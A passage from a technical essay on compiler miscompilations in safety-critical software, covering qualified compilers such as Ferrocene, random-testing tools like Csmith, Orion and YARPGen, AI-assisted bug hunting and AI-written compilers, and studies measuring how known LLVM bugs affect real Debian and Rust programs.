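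LLVM bug 3115 illustrates why that indication is weak. Suppose a suite contained one test with the expression `X && 0` and another with `1 && 1`. For `X && 0`, Clang would have computed the right side and stored it in the wrong place, but the answer would still have been correct because a 0 decides the result. For `1 && 1`, it would have correctly run the code that handles two known sides. Both tests pass, but together they run all the code that miscompiled `(1 ^ l_19) && 1`. Comparing the functions that ran would show no gap, and although comparing individual branches might show one, it would not show which earlier passes had already changed the code.

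Rapita Systems gives an example of what inspection can find beyond conformance. An avionics company wanted to use a commercial Ada compiler on several projects, and Rapita's engineers examined the object code it produced for a large set of test cases, looking for code that was non-deterministic or too complex. They found issues that they classed as "dangerous" or "questionable", and the company wrote guidance for avoiding them. Rapita does not say how many issues there were or whether any was a miscompilation.

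### Known bugs, the safety manual and the audit

The vendor lists bugs found through testing and customer reports, along with workarounds. Arm (2024) publishes such lists for its safety compilers. Functional safety managers can cite them in the planning that ISO 26262 requires, and developers can use them to check whether a defect could affect their code.

The lists also show that defects are still found in certified compilers. Arm released version 6.16LTS of its safety compiler in October 2021, updated the list of that version's known safety-related defects in August 2024, and issued another edition in April 2025 (Arm, 2025). These updates count in Arm's favour, because customers can avoid a defect they know about. But a team that qualified the compiler in 2021 and never checked the list again would have missed any defects added later.

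Defect lists for old compiler versions can be awkward to keep current. In *Request for Updated Known Defects*, a post on Texas Instruments' support forum, a railway team working towards SIL 4 asked whether the lists of open and closed defects it had received for one compiler version in 2019 were still valid. The team had used the lists as evidence in its tool qualification report.

The safety manual lists the configurations and features the project may use, the precautions it must take and workarounds for the known bugs. A project that ignores the manual uses the compiler outside the use case the vendor tested, even if the compiler has a certificate.

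The assessor mostly examines how the vendor works. Arm's process report, for example, covers every aspect of creating the compiler, from handling requirements onward. An audit can establish that a vendor tests each release, records failures and tells customers about them. These practices are good reasons to expect fewer bugs, but an audit does not measure how many remain.

Changing the compiler version or an option requires repeating much of the process. BUGSENG argues that automating the tests makes such changes easier, because a team can rerun the suite whenever it switches compilers or works around a defect.

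### Ferrocene

Ferrocene is a version of the standard compiler for Rust, a language designed to prevent memory errors. The German company Ferrous Systems maintains it, and TÜV SÜD assesses it. According to Ferrocene's website, *Safety-Qualified Rust Toolchain for Critical Systems*, the code and full qualification documents are open source, whereas most vendors give such documents only to customers.

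The claimed levels are ASIL D for cars, SIL 3 for industry and Class C for medical software. The automotive claim covers TCL3, so it extends to projects whose own tests would catch few compiler errors. IEC 62304 has no scheme for qualifying compilers, so the medical claim presumably means that the assessor considers the evidence suitable for Class C work. For SIL 4 and Level C in aviation, Ferrous Systems offers only to support the customer's own certification.

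Older texts give a different industrial safety level for Ferrocene. Ferrous Systems claimed SIL 4 when it announced version 25.02.0, but its next quarterly announcement, *Ferrocene 25.05.0 now available!*, gives SIL 3. The front page of Ferrocene's code repository still shows SIL 4. A buyer should rely on the certificate for the version in use.

Some of the components that come with a compiler are certified to a lower level than the compiler itself, or not at all. Rust's core library provides basic functions that end up inside the product, but only a subset of it is certified, at the lower levels of ASIL B and SIL 2. Developers can turn on a warning for code that uses functions outside that subset. Cargo, which most Rust programmers use to build their projects, is not qualified. Ferrous Systems' *What is Ferrocene?*, a set of training slides, suggests calling the compiler from a simple script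 for production builds.

Ferrocene's targets, the processors and operating systems for which it produces code, include Linux, QNX, Red Hat's in-vehicle Linux and processors with no operating system. Ferrous Systems distinguishes qualified targets from "supported" and "experimental" ones, which carry no qualification. Even a qualified target has limits. Ferrous Systems' *Ferrocene 26.05.0 now available!* describes the addition of a Cortex-M4 processor option to one target and a Cortex-A53 option to another. The same release can run on Arm-based Linux computers, but it is qualified there only when compiling for Red Hat's system.

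Every qualified target must pass the Rust test suite. The Rust project itself tests only its most important targets, so Ferrous Systems runs separate test machines for the others. Florian's post on the company's blog, *Qualifying Rust without forking*, describes a daily import of changes from the main Rust project and a rule meant to keep buggy code out of the official version. The assessor reviewed this strategy and had no outstanding questions. Gilcher and Bovensiepen (2024) add that Ferrocene runs in a "paranoid mode", which is slower than the ordinary compiler but catches more bugs.

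Conformance tests need a standard to test against, and Rust had no official one, so Ferrous Systems wrote a specification. *The Ferrocene Language Specification is here* explains that it documents how the existing compiler behaves, and that if the two disagree, the specification changes. This is partly circular, because a mistake in the compiler could become part of the definition of correct behaviour, so the specification is weaker evidence than one written independently. The danger is smaller for miscompilations than for general language rules, because if the optimiser makes one particular addition give the wrong answer, nobody is likely to write that answer into a specification.

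Ferrous Systems gives subscribers a list of known problems and promises a fix or details of a workaround for any compiler bug. It publishes four stable releases a year, and only these come with signed qualification documents. The company tries to keep each stable release available for two years and to track its known problems during that time. Builds between stable releases all go through the automated tests but not necessarily full qualification, which Florian notes still needs considerable human effort.

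A quarterly cycle brings fixes quickly, but also new code. Version 26.05.0 took in changes from five Rust releases, 1.93.0 to 1.95.0.

### Confidence from use

A team can also qualify a compiler by pointing to its history of use, a method ISO 26262 calls "increased confidence from use". If many engineers have used a compiler for years and reported few problems, serious bugs in the features they use are less likely. But it is hard to know what that history contains.

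A useful record would identify the exact version, options and target behind each build, because experience with one build of GCC is weak evidence about another that somebody has patched, as Ubuntu's faulty version showed. The record would also measure how much different source code the compiler had translated. Compiling a thousand different programs would provide much better evidence than rebuilding the same brake software every night for a year, which repeats one task 365 times.

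The record would have to explain how users would have noticed a wrong translation, because a project that hardly tested its object code can report no malfunctions even if the compiler made errors. The list of malfunctions would also need the outcome of each investigation, including those that traced the problem to undefined behaviour in the source code.

A vendor can collect this evidence better than any single customer because it receives reports from all of them. Public defect lists record malfunctions but not how much the compiler was used, so five defects found over ten projects look the same as five found over ten thousand. Statisticians can use a failure-free history to put an upper limit on the likely failure rate, but only if they know how many real opportunities for failure it contained.

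Even without such records, a compiler's wide use is some evidence that it is reliable, because users have had many chances to notice and report errors in common constructs compiled for common processors with common options. This evidence is much weaker for a rarely used chip or an unusual set of options.

### Do qualified compilers contain fewer miscompilations?

Nobody appears to have published an independent comparison of the number of miscompilations in a qualified compiler and in the mainstream compiler it is based on. Vendors describe their tests, processes and defect lists, but these don't include such a comparison.

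Florian calls Ferrocene the ordinary Rust compiler, "unmodified". Shortly before the first qualification, Ferrous Systems reported that Ferrocene's compiler and library code differed from the main Rust project's only in support for one operating system and the temporary implementation of one feature. A customer who compiles the same program with the same Rust version, options and target should therefore get the same miscompilation from either compiler, unless one of Ferrocene's extra checks stops the compilation. With Ferrocene, the customer gains testing on more targets, notice of known problems and longer support.

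Ferrous Systems also sends its fixes to the main project, so its testing can improve both compilers without making them differ. Its training slides cite two fixes for bugs that the main project had missed. Gilcher and Bovensiepen found that the Rust project already tested its compiler very thoroughly, which suggests that qualification may add little on the most popular targets.

When a vendor modifies an existing compiler, as Arm does with Clang and LLVM for its safety compiler, it is less clear whether the result is more reliable than the original. The vendor could improve reliability by holding back new features and fixing reported bugs, but its own changes could introduce errors. Comparing the lengths of the two compilers' defect lists would not show which is more reliable, because a vendor that searches harder for defects will list more.

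## Why testing misses miscompilations and how random programs find them

The number of defects people find in a compiler depends heavily on how they look for them. Researchers have used fuzzing, which tests a compiler with randomly generated programs, to find hundreds of miscompilations in compilers whose developers already ran large test suites.

### What makes a miscompilation hard to catch

Tests can cover only a sample of the programs a compiler may have to translate, and even a single function can have too many inputs to test them all. A function that takes two 32-bit integers has 2⁶⁴ possible pairs of inputs, which would take more than 500 years to test at a billion pairs a second.

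Many bugs also appear only under an unusual combination of conditions. An optimisation typically analyses the code, checks that a transformation is safe and then applies it. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) found in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* that a faulty safety check was the most common root cause of the bugs they discovered. For example, one version of LLVM simplified conditions of the form `(x == c1) || (x < c2)`, where `c1` and `c2` are constants, to `x < c2` if `c1` was smaller than `c2`. This is safe when `c1` really is smaller, because the second half then covers the first. But LLVM's check compared the constants as unsigned numbers, and −3 read as an unsigned 32-bit number is 4,294,967,293. The compiler therefore treated 0 as smaller than −3 and wrongly reduced `(x == 0) || (x < -3)` to `x < -3`. A test with two positive constants would pass, and so would a test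 with 0 and −3 that never set `x` to 0.

As with bug 3115, coverage figures don't reveal this kind of gap. GCC's own C tests ran 75.13% of the lines and 46.26% of the branches in GCC's source code. When Yang and colleagues added 10,000 random programs, each figure rose by less than one percentage point, even though random programs were exposing bugs that the existing tests had missed. Their best guess is that line and branch coverage are too shallow, and that a measure of paths or values would have shown a larger difference.

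A tester also has to know the right answer. The author of a handwritten test works it out from the language standard, which is slow, and nobody does that for programs that a computer generates by the million. In *Finding Compiler Bugs by Removing Dead Code*, Regehr counts the need for an "oracle", the testers' term for a way to tell if a run was wrong, among the things that make testing hard.

Undefined behaviour also causes false alarms, because two correct compilers may give different results for a program that contains it. Random C code contains a lot of undefined behaviour unless the generator prevents it.

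### Differential testing with Csmith

Differential testing, which McKeeman named in 1998, avoids the need for a known answer by comparing compilers with each other. Csmith, the generator that Yang and colleagues built, works like this:

1. Csmith writes a random C program that ends by printing a checksum, a single number computed from the final values of the program's global variables.
2. A script compiles the program with several compilers, or with one compiler at several optimisation levels.
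3. The script runs every executable and compares the checksums.
4. If the checksums differ, at least one compiler is wrong. With three or more compilers the majority wins, and suspicion falls on the minority.
5. The tester cuts the program down to a few lines that still show the fault, because compiler developers ignore reports that consist of a huge random program.

Voting would mislead if several compilers made the same mistake. Yang and colleagues never saw two unrelated compilers produce the same wrong checksum. They suspect this is because most bugs are in passes that work on a compiler's intermediate language, which differs a great deal between compilers. They acknowledge that a mistake shared by every compiler would go unnoticed.

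The comparison only works if each program has one meaning. Csmith's programs must therefore avoid undefined behaviour, and their results must not depend on any of the 52 kinds of unspecified behaviour in the 1999 C standard, where the compiler may choose among several options. Csmith builds a program piece by piece and keeps a piece only after checking it. It avoids some hazards by restricting the form of the code. For example, variables get a value close to their declarations, and functions never call themselves. To avoid other hazards, Csmith tracks which objects each pointer may point to and discards code that would use an invalid pointer. It also records what each expression reads and writes, so it discards `p + f()` if `f` might change `p`, since C does not fix which side the program evaluates first. Csmith wraps operations that could overflow an integer in small functions that check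 the numbers at run time. About a tenth of the programs seem never to finish, and the script stops them after a time limit.

These precautions reduce the variety of the test programs. The 2011 version of Csmith generated no strings, floating-point numbers, unions, recursion, function pointers or dynamically allocated memory. Floating point is the most serious omission for safety work, since much control software uses it.

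### The 2011 results

Over three years, Yang and colleagues tested eleven compilers: GCC, LLVM, three other open-source compilers, five commercial ones and CompCert. They reported more than 325 bugs that the developers had not known about. Every compiler, including several routinely used for safety-critical embedded systems, crashed on some valid programs and silently miscompiled others. A few hours of testing found both kinds of error in each commercial compiler. The team reported a few of these errors and moved on, because the vendors did not welcome potential bad publicity from people who weren't paying customers.

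Most of the reports therefore concern GCC (79) and LLVM (202). Of these 281 bugs, 95 produced wrong code and the rest were crashes. GCC's developers classed 25 of the GCC bugs as release-blocking. Turning optimisation off helped, but two wrong-code bugs in GCC and nine in LLVM still appeared at `-O0`. Each bug cost less than $1,000 to find, including salaries and machines.

The Csmith team also ran a million random programs through eleven versions of GCC and ten of LLVM, at five optimisation levels, which took 20 machines a week and a half. LLVM's rate of wrong-code errors peaked at 7.5% in version 2.4 and fell to 0.0002% in version 2.8. GCC's rate stayed below 0.05% and was 0.0054% in version 4.5.0. The improvement is real, but developers had been fixing bugs found with Csmith, so the last figures partly reflect how well they had fixed the errors that this one generator exposes.

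The first miscompilation the team found in CompCert was in version 1.6 for PowerPC processors, which miscompiled a function that returns `-1 <= (1 && x)`. The right side of the comparison is 0 or 1, so the answer is always 1, but the compiled function returned 0. An unsigned comparison would give 0, because it treats −1 as the largest possible number. This bug and five like it were in the front end, the part that reads C, which the proof did not cover at that time. Partly in response, CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end.

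Two more bugs came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted the limit on the size of a number in a 16-bit field. CompCert therefore produced instructions with numbers too large for the field, but the assembler rejected them, so they could not end up in a running program unnoticed. The team also found a handful of crashes. They found no errors in CompCert's optimisation passes, though they had found bugs there in every other compiler they tested. By early 2011 they had used about six years of processor time, and the development version of CompCert was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong code.

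That is strong evidence for the passes that Csmith exercised, but it does not cover floating point or the other features that Csmith left out. CompCert also performs fewer optimisations than GCC or LLVM, so it had fewer chances to introduce errors.

### Deleting code that never runs

Le, Afshari and Su at the University of California, Davis, found a way to test a compiler without a second one to compare it with. Suppose a program P and a set of inputs I. A second program Q is equivalent to P modulo those inputs if

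P(i) = Q(i) for every i in I

The two programs may behave differently on other inputs. If a compiler translates both and the results differ for some i in I, it has miscompiled at least one of them. Le, Afshari and Su, in *Compiler Validation via Equivalence Modulo Inputs*, describe an easy way to make Q: run P on the inputs, note which statements never execute, and delete some of them at random. Deleting statements that never ran cannot change the result for those inputs or add undefined behaviour, so the method avoids most of the work that went into Csmith. Their tool, Orion, has about 1,500 lines of code, compared with 30,000 to 40,000 for Csmith.

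One of their finds began with a small program from GCC's own test suite, which every compiler they tried had compiled correctly. Its main function fills three small structures, each with three one-byte fields, and passes them to a function `f` along with an integer. The function `f` then makes ten checks such as

```c
if (x.c != 10) abort();
```

where `abort()` stops the program with an error. All ten values are right, so no `abort()` ever runs and the program ends normally.

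1. Orion compiled the program without optimisation, ran it and recorded that none of the ten `abort()` calls had executed.
2. It deleted five of the calls. The new program must also end normally, since the remaining five checks still succeed.
3. It compiled the new program with Clang at several optimisation levels. The shorter `f` was now small enough for Clang to copy its body into the main function, an optimisation called inlining.
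4. Inlining let one pass replace the setting-up of a structure with a single 32-bit load. A 32-bit load covers four bytes, and the structure has only three.
5. A later pass noticed the access past the end, took it for undefined behaviour and left out the instructions that should have filled the structure.
6. The compiled program gave a different result from the original, and Orion reported a miscompilation.

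The original source code had no undefined behaviour, but one part of the compiler introduced the fourth byte and another then treated it as the programmer's error. The original test missed the bug only because `f` was slightly too long to inline. A developer who fixed the bug called it "very, very concerning".

In eleven months Le and colleagues reported 195 suspected bugs in GCC and LLVM. By March 2014 developers had confirmed 147 as separate bugs and fixed 110. Wrong-code bugs made up 95 of the 147, a much larger share than in the Csmith study. Orion found about 40 wrong-code bugs in GCC in that time, roughly as many as Csmith had found over several years, even though GCC's developers had already fixed many of the bugs Csmith found. Nearly all the bugs came from deleting parts of programs that Csmith had generated, none of which had triggered a bug before the deletions. The team also tested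 CompCert, less heavily, and found a few front-end problems but no bugs in its proved parts.

Le and colleagues suggest that software makers could use the method on their own code. It would suit a safety project in one respect, because although the complete test suite for a Level A system executes every statement, any single test skips many of them, so there would be plenty to delete. But the discrepancies it finds can be hard to trace. When Le and colleagues tried real open-source programs, they saw many discrepancies but could reduce only one, a GCC crash, to an example small enough to report. An aerospace team that found such a discrepancy would know that something was wrong somewhere in thousands of lines, and would have to rule out undefined behaviour in its own source code before blaming the compiler.

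### YARPGen and the limits of any one generator

A generator eventually stops finding new bugs in a compiler. Csmith had reached that point with GCC and LLVM when Orion and its successors found many bugs in both. Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr (2020), in *Random Testing for C and C++ Compilers with YARPGen*, conclude that this happens because biases in the programs a generator produces keep it from reaching some parts of the compiler. A compiler that handles millions of programs from one generator correctly may therefore still fail quickly on programs from another.

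Csmith surrounds its arithmetic with safety checks, which can hide the patterns that trigger optimisations. YARPGen, another random program generator, avoids this by tracking the actual value of every variable as it writes the program, so it can change only the operations that would be undefined. If `a` is 2,147,483,647, the largest 32-bit signed integer, and `b` is 1, then `a + b` would overflow, so YARPGen writes `a - b` instead. It turns a division by zero into a multiplication. YARPGen puts the values in a separate file, so the compiler cannot use them and has to produce code that works for any legal input.

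YARPGen also keeps its programs varied with generation policies, which change what it tends to generate from one piece of code to the next. With these policies, GCC applied the targeted optimisations 40% more often and LLVM 20% more often.

In two years, YARPGen found 83 new bugs in GCC, 62 in LLVM and 76 in Intel's C++ compiler. The team classed 106 of the 221 as wrong code, though some of those in GCC were false warnings from GCC's checker for undefined behaviour. Users of real software independently rediscovered about 10% of the LLVM bugs. For instance, LibreOffice's developers ran into a miscompilation that YARPGen had shown with a single line of bitwise arithmetic.

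The 2020 version generated no function calls and had only experimental support for loops and floating point. *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers for C++ and Data-Parallel Languages*, by Livinskii, Babokin and Regehr, describes a rebuilt version that targeted loops and found 122 more bugs.

### Testing a compiler against itself

The Solidity compiler, which translates smart contracts (programs that run on the Ethereum blockchain and often move money), has no close rival to compare it with. *Finding and Understanding Miscompilation Bugs in the Solidity Compiler* (Shastry, 2026) describes more than three years of work at the Ethereum Foundation with a generator called SolSmith. The test compiles each random contract twice with the same compiler, either turning the optimiser on or switching from the old code generator to the new one for the second compilation. It then runs both versions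 and compares their output, their status and the changes they make to the blockchain's stored data. Both versions share the part of the compiler that reads the source code, so a fault there can affect them equally and go undetected.

SolSmith found 25 miscompilations, none of which users had reported. Shastry could date the introduction of 22, and the median time from introduction to repair was 134 days. Seven had lasted more than a year, and the oldest about seven years. Developers fixed 17 before release. The other eight needed public security alerts, but none was rated high or critical, mainly because the code patterns that triggered them seemed unlikely in real contracts. The worst, rated medium to high, silently removed a write to permanent storage.

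One of the bugs involved an optimisation that had a mathematical proof. The rule replaces X × (1 shifted left by Y places) with X shifted left by Y places, which always gives the same number. But the optimised code computed Y before X. In Shastry's example, X comes from a function that stores the value 2 and returns it, and Y comes from a function that reads the stored value, initially 0. The original order gives 2 × 4 = 8, while the optimised order reads 0 first and gives 2. The proof covered the arithmetic but not the functions' side effects.

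This study is more useful to safety engineers than its subject suggests. The makers of a compiler for an unusual chip could test it against itself in the same way. The most common cause was an insufficient safety check, which accounted for 11 of the 25 cases and matches what Yang and colleagues saw in C compilers. The bugs' long lifetimes are also worrying for products that are hard to update, and a deployed contract cannot be changed at all.

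The severity ratings don't carry over well to other languages, because they depend on what people write in Solidity. The 134-day figure includes bugs that never reached users, so it overstates how long users were typically exposed. But it covers only bugs that somebody has found, and the ones still hidden may be older.

### Language models as testers and compiler writers

Language models can write plausible C, but the first attempts to test compilers with them found only crashes. Ni and Li (2025), in *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing*, say this is because the programs were short and often invalid. Programs from Fuzz4All, an earlier tool, averaged 18 lines, and only 37% were valid C. Fuzz4All produced about 16,000 valid programs a day, while Csmith can write about a million overnight.

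Ni and Li's own tool, LegoFuzz, uses the model only to prepare functions for building tests. The model rewrites functions from 146 open-source projects so that each stands alone and works on numbers. The tool then runs every function on random inputs, discards the invalid functions and records what the others return. This gave a library of more than half a million functions. An ordinary program then joins functions into larger tests by replacing a value with a call that returns the same value. If `b` doubles its input, for example, `x > 10` can become `x > b(5)`. The resulting tests can be tens of thousands of lines long. LegoFuzz found 66 bugs in GCC and LLVM, 30 of them miscompilations.

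Models can also search the compiler's source code directly. The compiler engineer Lebar (2026) described both this approach and fuzzing in *Finding Miscompiles for Fun, Not Profit*. In three days, an AI-written fuzzer found about 40 programs that NVIDIA's low-level graphics compiler miscompiled, some of them probably because of the same bug. Lebar then had AI agents read LLVM's code, 50 at a time. In the part that produces code for x86 processors, they reported almost two bugs a minute, and the afternoon's run cost more than $10,000. Lebar had checked only about a fifth of the x86 reports. The agents were sometimes wrong, and their finds were less serious on average than the fuzzer's, which were all programs shown to be miscompiled.

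One of the checked reports was alarming, though. LLVM could split an atomic store, which other processors must see as a single step, into two ordinary stores. Such code works almost every time but occasionally corrupts data. The bug would have been very hard to find by random testing, because a test program would have to be interrupted between the two stores. Days later, Lebar added that a newer model seemed to find serious bugs at perhaps a fifth of the cost.

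Random testing has found miscompilations in a compiler written by AI agents. In early 2026 Anthropic announced that 16 copies of its model Claude had built a C compiler in two weeks. *Evaluating Claude's C Compiler Against GCC* (shbhmrzd, 2026) reports that the company gave a pass rate of 99% on GCC's "torture" tests, a fixed suite. Yet Regehr (2026) recounts that the compiler miscompiled 14 of 101 random programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr gave small failing examples to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which made 11 repairs. Overnight runs of about 200,000 new programs from each generator then found no more miscompilations. Regehr describes the original bugs as surface-level mistakes that a serious compiler would not contain, whereas most bugs in production compilers are in their optimisers.

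*Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026), published in August, reports a similar experiment. Agents wrote a C compiler in 123 hours for $44 in model fees. Of 100 Csmith programs, 61 passed at first, 29 did not compile, 6 were miscompiled and 4 ran out of time. After repairs, 93 passed, and the other seven also ran out of time under the established Clang compiler. The agents had repaired the compiler against the same 100 programs, so the second result shows that they fixed those faults but is weak evidence of how the compiler would handle new programs. Regehr's fresh programs test that better.

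The Axon compiler, which an AI agent wrote together with its proofs, also needed random testing. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, generated short random sequences of machine instructions, ran each on a real processor and on the mathematical model that the proofs rely on, and compared the results. Other tests looked for optimisations that the proved checker rejected. Most of the random inputs exposed a defect or a rejection. After AI agents made a few repairs, newly generated inputs exposed neither.

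### What the bug counts show

| Tool | Compilers | Bugs | Miscompilations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Csmith, to November 2013 | GCC, LLVM, CompCert and others | 481 | about 120 |
| Orion and its successors, to 2019 | GCC, LLVM | more than 1,600 | about 550 |
| YARPGen, 2020 version | GCC, LLVM, Intel | 221 | 106 |
| LegoFuzz, 2025 | GCC, LLVM | 66 | 30 |
| SolSmith, 2026 | Solidity | 189 | 25 |

The first two rows come from Marcozzi and colleagues. The table shows that widely used compilers have contained many miscompilations that their own test suites missed, and that each new method has found more. In the studies that counted repairs, developers fixed most of the bugs, so they evidently considered them real. A safety project's compiler therefore probably contains a latent miscompilation, whether or not the compiler has a certificate.

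The table counts each miscompilation once, however often it affects users. The random programs are designed to combine features in ways that people rarely do, but users have run into some of the same bugs. Compiler developers marked at least eight later reports as duplicates of wrong-code bugs that Csmith had found, and a bug found by Orion turned out to break the video player MPlayer. Nobody knows how many users hit a bug without recognising it.

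The counts also depend on where researchers searched. Yang and colleagues stopped after finding a few bugs in each commercial compiler, and Le and colleagues concentrated on GCC because its developers answered quickly. As with vendors' defect lists, a longer list does not mean a worse compiler. Marcozzi and colleagues compiled real programs using LLVM with and without a sample of its known bugs, and the bugs seldom changed what the programs did.

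## How often known compiler bugs change real programs

A few researchers have measured how compiler bugs affect real software instead of counting the bugs. Two teams compiled existing programs with and without known compiler bugs and compared the results. Others searched software project histories for compiler bugs that developers had run into.

### Following 45 bugs into Debian

Marcozzi and colleagues studied 45 miscompilation bugs that the developers of Clang and LLVM had fixed. Random-testing tools had found 27, and users compiling their own programs had reported 10. The other 8 came from Alive, a tool that tries to prove individual LLVM optimisations correct. The team then compiled 309 packages, totalling more than 10 million lines of C and C++, from Debian, a free operating system. They included the Apache web server and the Grep search tool. Every package had a test suite and compiled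 to the same binary each time, and LLVM's developers did not already use any of them for regular testing.

A fixed bug is convenient to study because researchers can build two compilers that differ only in the fix. For each bug and each package, the team worked through three stages:

1. Did the fault occur? The team altered the fixed compiler so that it printed one warning when it reached the repaired code and another when the conditions for the old fault were present.
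2. Did the binary change? The team compiled the package with the faulty and the fixed compiler and counted the functions whose instructions differed.
3. Did the program behave differently? The team ran the package's test suite on both binaries. For some bugs that changed no test result, they also examined a sample of the altered functions by hand and tried to construct inputs that would reveal a difference.

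LLVM bug 21242 shows how the numbers shrink at each stage. LLVM replaced x × 2ⁿ with a faster operation, shifting x left by n places. For 32-bit signed integers this is wrong when n is 31 and x is 1, because the two operations have different overflow rules. The compiler cannot know the run-time value of x, so it had to print the second warning whatever that value might be. The compiler reached the repaired code in 253 of the 309 packages and printed the second warning in 151. The two binaries differed in 130 functions across 50 packages, and no test result changed.

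The table gives the number of bugs that got as far as each stage in at least one package.

| Who found the bugs | Bugs | Compiler reached the repaired code | Fault may have occurred | Binary changed | Test result changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-testing tools | 27 | 27 | 22 | 12 | 1 |
| Alive | 8 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Users | 10 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| All | 45 | 42 | 28 | 16 | 2 |

Testing 45 bugs on 309 packages produced 13,826 successful builds. The compiler reached the repaired code in 64% of them, and the fault may have occurred in 23%. The binary changed in 705 builds, or 5%, and a test result changed in two. The 23% figure is too high because the team could write exact conditions for when the fault occurs for only five of the 27 bugs from random testing, and the checks for most of the others sometimes gave false alarms.

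The share of functions affected is smaller still. The packages compiled to about 202,000 functions with one compiler, and an average bug changed roughly one in a thousand of them. But 29 of the 45 bugs changed no functions, and a single loop-unrolling bug accounted for 4,997 of the 8,425 changes.

### What the wrong code did

One of the two test failures was in zsh, a program that runs typed commands. To read a list of options, zsh temporarily replaces the colon at the end of the list with a stop marker. It puts the colon back early only if it meets an invalid option. The faulty compiler moved that step to before the loop that reads the options. The loop therefore ran past the end of the list, treated the colon as an invalid option and reported an error for a valid command.

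The other failure was in LevelDB, a database program from Google. One of its functions builds the path of a file by joining a directory name to a file name. The faulty compiler reused the memory that held the file name before the program had finished with it, so the file name could be empty. LevelDB then tried to write to a directory as if it were a file, and reported an error.

Because the team had seen so few failures, they repeated the experiment on SQLite, a database program known for its thorough test suite, which runs more than 98% of SQLite's 151,000 statements. The tests exposed one compiler bug, which affected the test program rather than SQLite. The test program needed the remainder of 232 divided by 78, which is 76, but the compiled code calculated 254. It then used this number to read from an array with only 79 entries and got a meaningless value. The miscompilation made correct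 software fail its test, but a miscompiled test could also pass software that should fail.

When the researchers examined altered functions by hand, they found that many of the differences were harmless. Compiler developers tend to fix bugs cautiously and switch off correct transformations along with the faulty one, so a fix that changes a binary often makes it slightly slower without correcting anything. Other functions were wrong, but the error would matter only in very unusual circumstances. The loop-unrolling bug, for example, gives a wrong result only if a loop runs more times than the largest unsigned integer, and one affected loop could run at most twice.

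Bug 11964 came closer to doing damage. It could make the compiled code subtract 1 twice where the program asked for it once, and it changed 52 functions in two packages. The researchers checked all 52 and found wrong values in the processor's registers, but the programs never used those values again.

The least reassuring case is bug 30935, in which LLVM moved a division out of a loop. The program then performed the division even when the loop would not have run, and could crash by dividing by zero. The bug changed only three functions in the 309 packages. In one, the surrounding code ruled out a zero divisor, and the other two were too hard to analyse. The researchers thought it "not unlikely" that other code would be vulnerable.

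### Bugs from random testing and bugs from users

Marcozzi and colleagues expected user-reported bugs to affect other real programs more often than bugs from artificial code, but found no sign of this. User-reported bugs changed the binary in 2% of builds, compared with 6% for bugs from random testing, and each group caused one test failure in the packages. The samples are too small to show that users' bugs matter less, but the result weakens the case for ignoring researchers' bug reports in favour of users'.

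Their explanation is that people have already compiled so much common code with a mature compiler that the bugs such code triggers have been found and fixed. The remaining bugs are corner cases, whoever finds them. Developers' severity labels were also a poor guide to how often a bug changed the binary. The four bugs marked as release-blocking did so in 0.8% of builds, compared with 6% for those marked "normal".

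### Rust programs on a small processor

Marcozzi's team studied bugs that mostly affected compilers from 2012 to 2016. *Proving the Wrong Program* (Tan, Chaliasos and Donaldson, 2026) repeated the study with recent bugs, a different language and a different kind of target. The two studies are not fully independent, because Alastair Donaldson of Imperial College London worked on both.

The target was a zero-knowledge virtual machine, which runs a program and produces a mathematical proof that it ran correctly. Blockchain systems use these proofs so that others can trust a result without repeating the calculation. The proof covers the object code, so if the compiler mistranslates the program, the machine produces a valid proof of the wrong result. A safety project faces a similar problem if it proves its source code correct and the compiler then mistranslates it.

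The team listed 124 LLVM miscompilations that developers fixed between July 2024 and September 2026 and that could plausibly affect Rust programs. That is nearly five a month, and the true number may be higher. Most of the bug reports contained examples in LLVM's intermediate language, so an AI agent tried to write ordinary Rust programs that triggered the same bugs. It succeeded for 60 of them. For another 32, only the intermediate-language example worked, which suggests that some reported miscompilations are hard to reach from normal source code. The team added 28 bugs reported against rustc, the standard Rust compiler, to the 60 that the agent had reproduced in Rust, for a total of 88.

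Of those 88 bugs, 48 produced a wrong result on SP1, the main virtual machine in the study. Another 15 could not, because the faulty and fixed versions of LLVM produced identical object code for SP1. Ten of these 15 depended on something SP1 lacked, such as vector instructions or floating-point hardware.

The researchers then compiled 13 existing programs from ten popular SP1 projects with the faulty and the fixed compiler for each of the 48 bugs. This gave 624 pairs of a program and a bug. In 72 pairs the program did not build, because it needed a newer version of rustc than the one that contained the bug. The other 552 pairs divide as follows:

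| Result | Pairs | Share of those that built |
|---|---|---|
| Identical binaries | 447 | 81% |
| Same instructions, different layout | 9 | 2% |
| Different instructions, same output on every input tried | 96 | 17% |

The first row is much stronger evidence than a passed test suite, because two identical binaries behave identically on every input. The last row depends on which inputs the team tried. They ran between 1 and 83 per program. Some came from the projects' own test data or live blockchain data, and others were prepared with an AI model's help. The team did not generate random inputs.

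As in the Debian study, most of the fixes behind the 96 differing pairs changed more code than the bugs could affect. For example, one LLVM optimisation keeps a value in a register while a loop runs and writes it to memory once at the end. LLVM sometimes did this even when the original loop might never have written to memory, so it could overwrite memory with an out-of-date value. The fix changed all 13 programs because Rust code often contains loops of this general type, but the bug could affect only a small part of that code.

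The share of changed binaries is 17%, against 5% in Debian, but the two figures are not comparable because Tan and colleagues used only bugs they had already seen produce wrong results on SP1. Many of the rustc fixes also affect optimisations that run on every function, including those in the standard library. Tan and colleagues also showed that a malicious contributor could write innocent-looking source code that triggers a known bug, so these low rates apply only to bugs triggered by accident.

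### What developers run into

Both experiments began with a list of bugs and looked for programs that they affected, whereas Zhong's *Understanding Compiler Bugs in Real Development* began with the programs. Zhong searched GitHub, a code-sharing website, for commits (recorded changes to a project's files) whose messages linked to a GCC or LLVM bug report. Removing duplicates left 644 commits from 495 projects, which mentioned 508 bugs.

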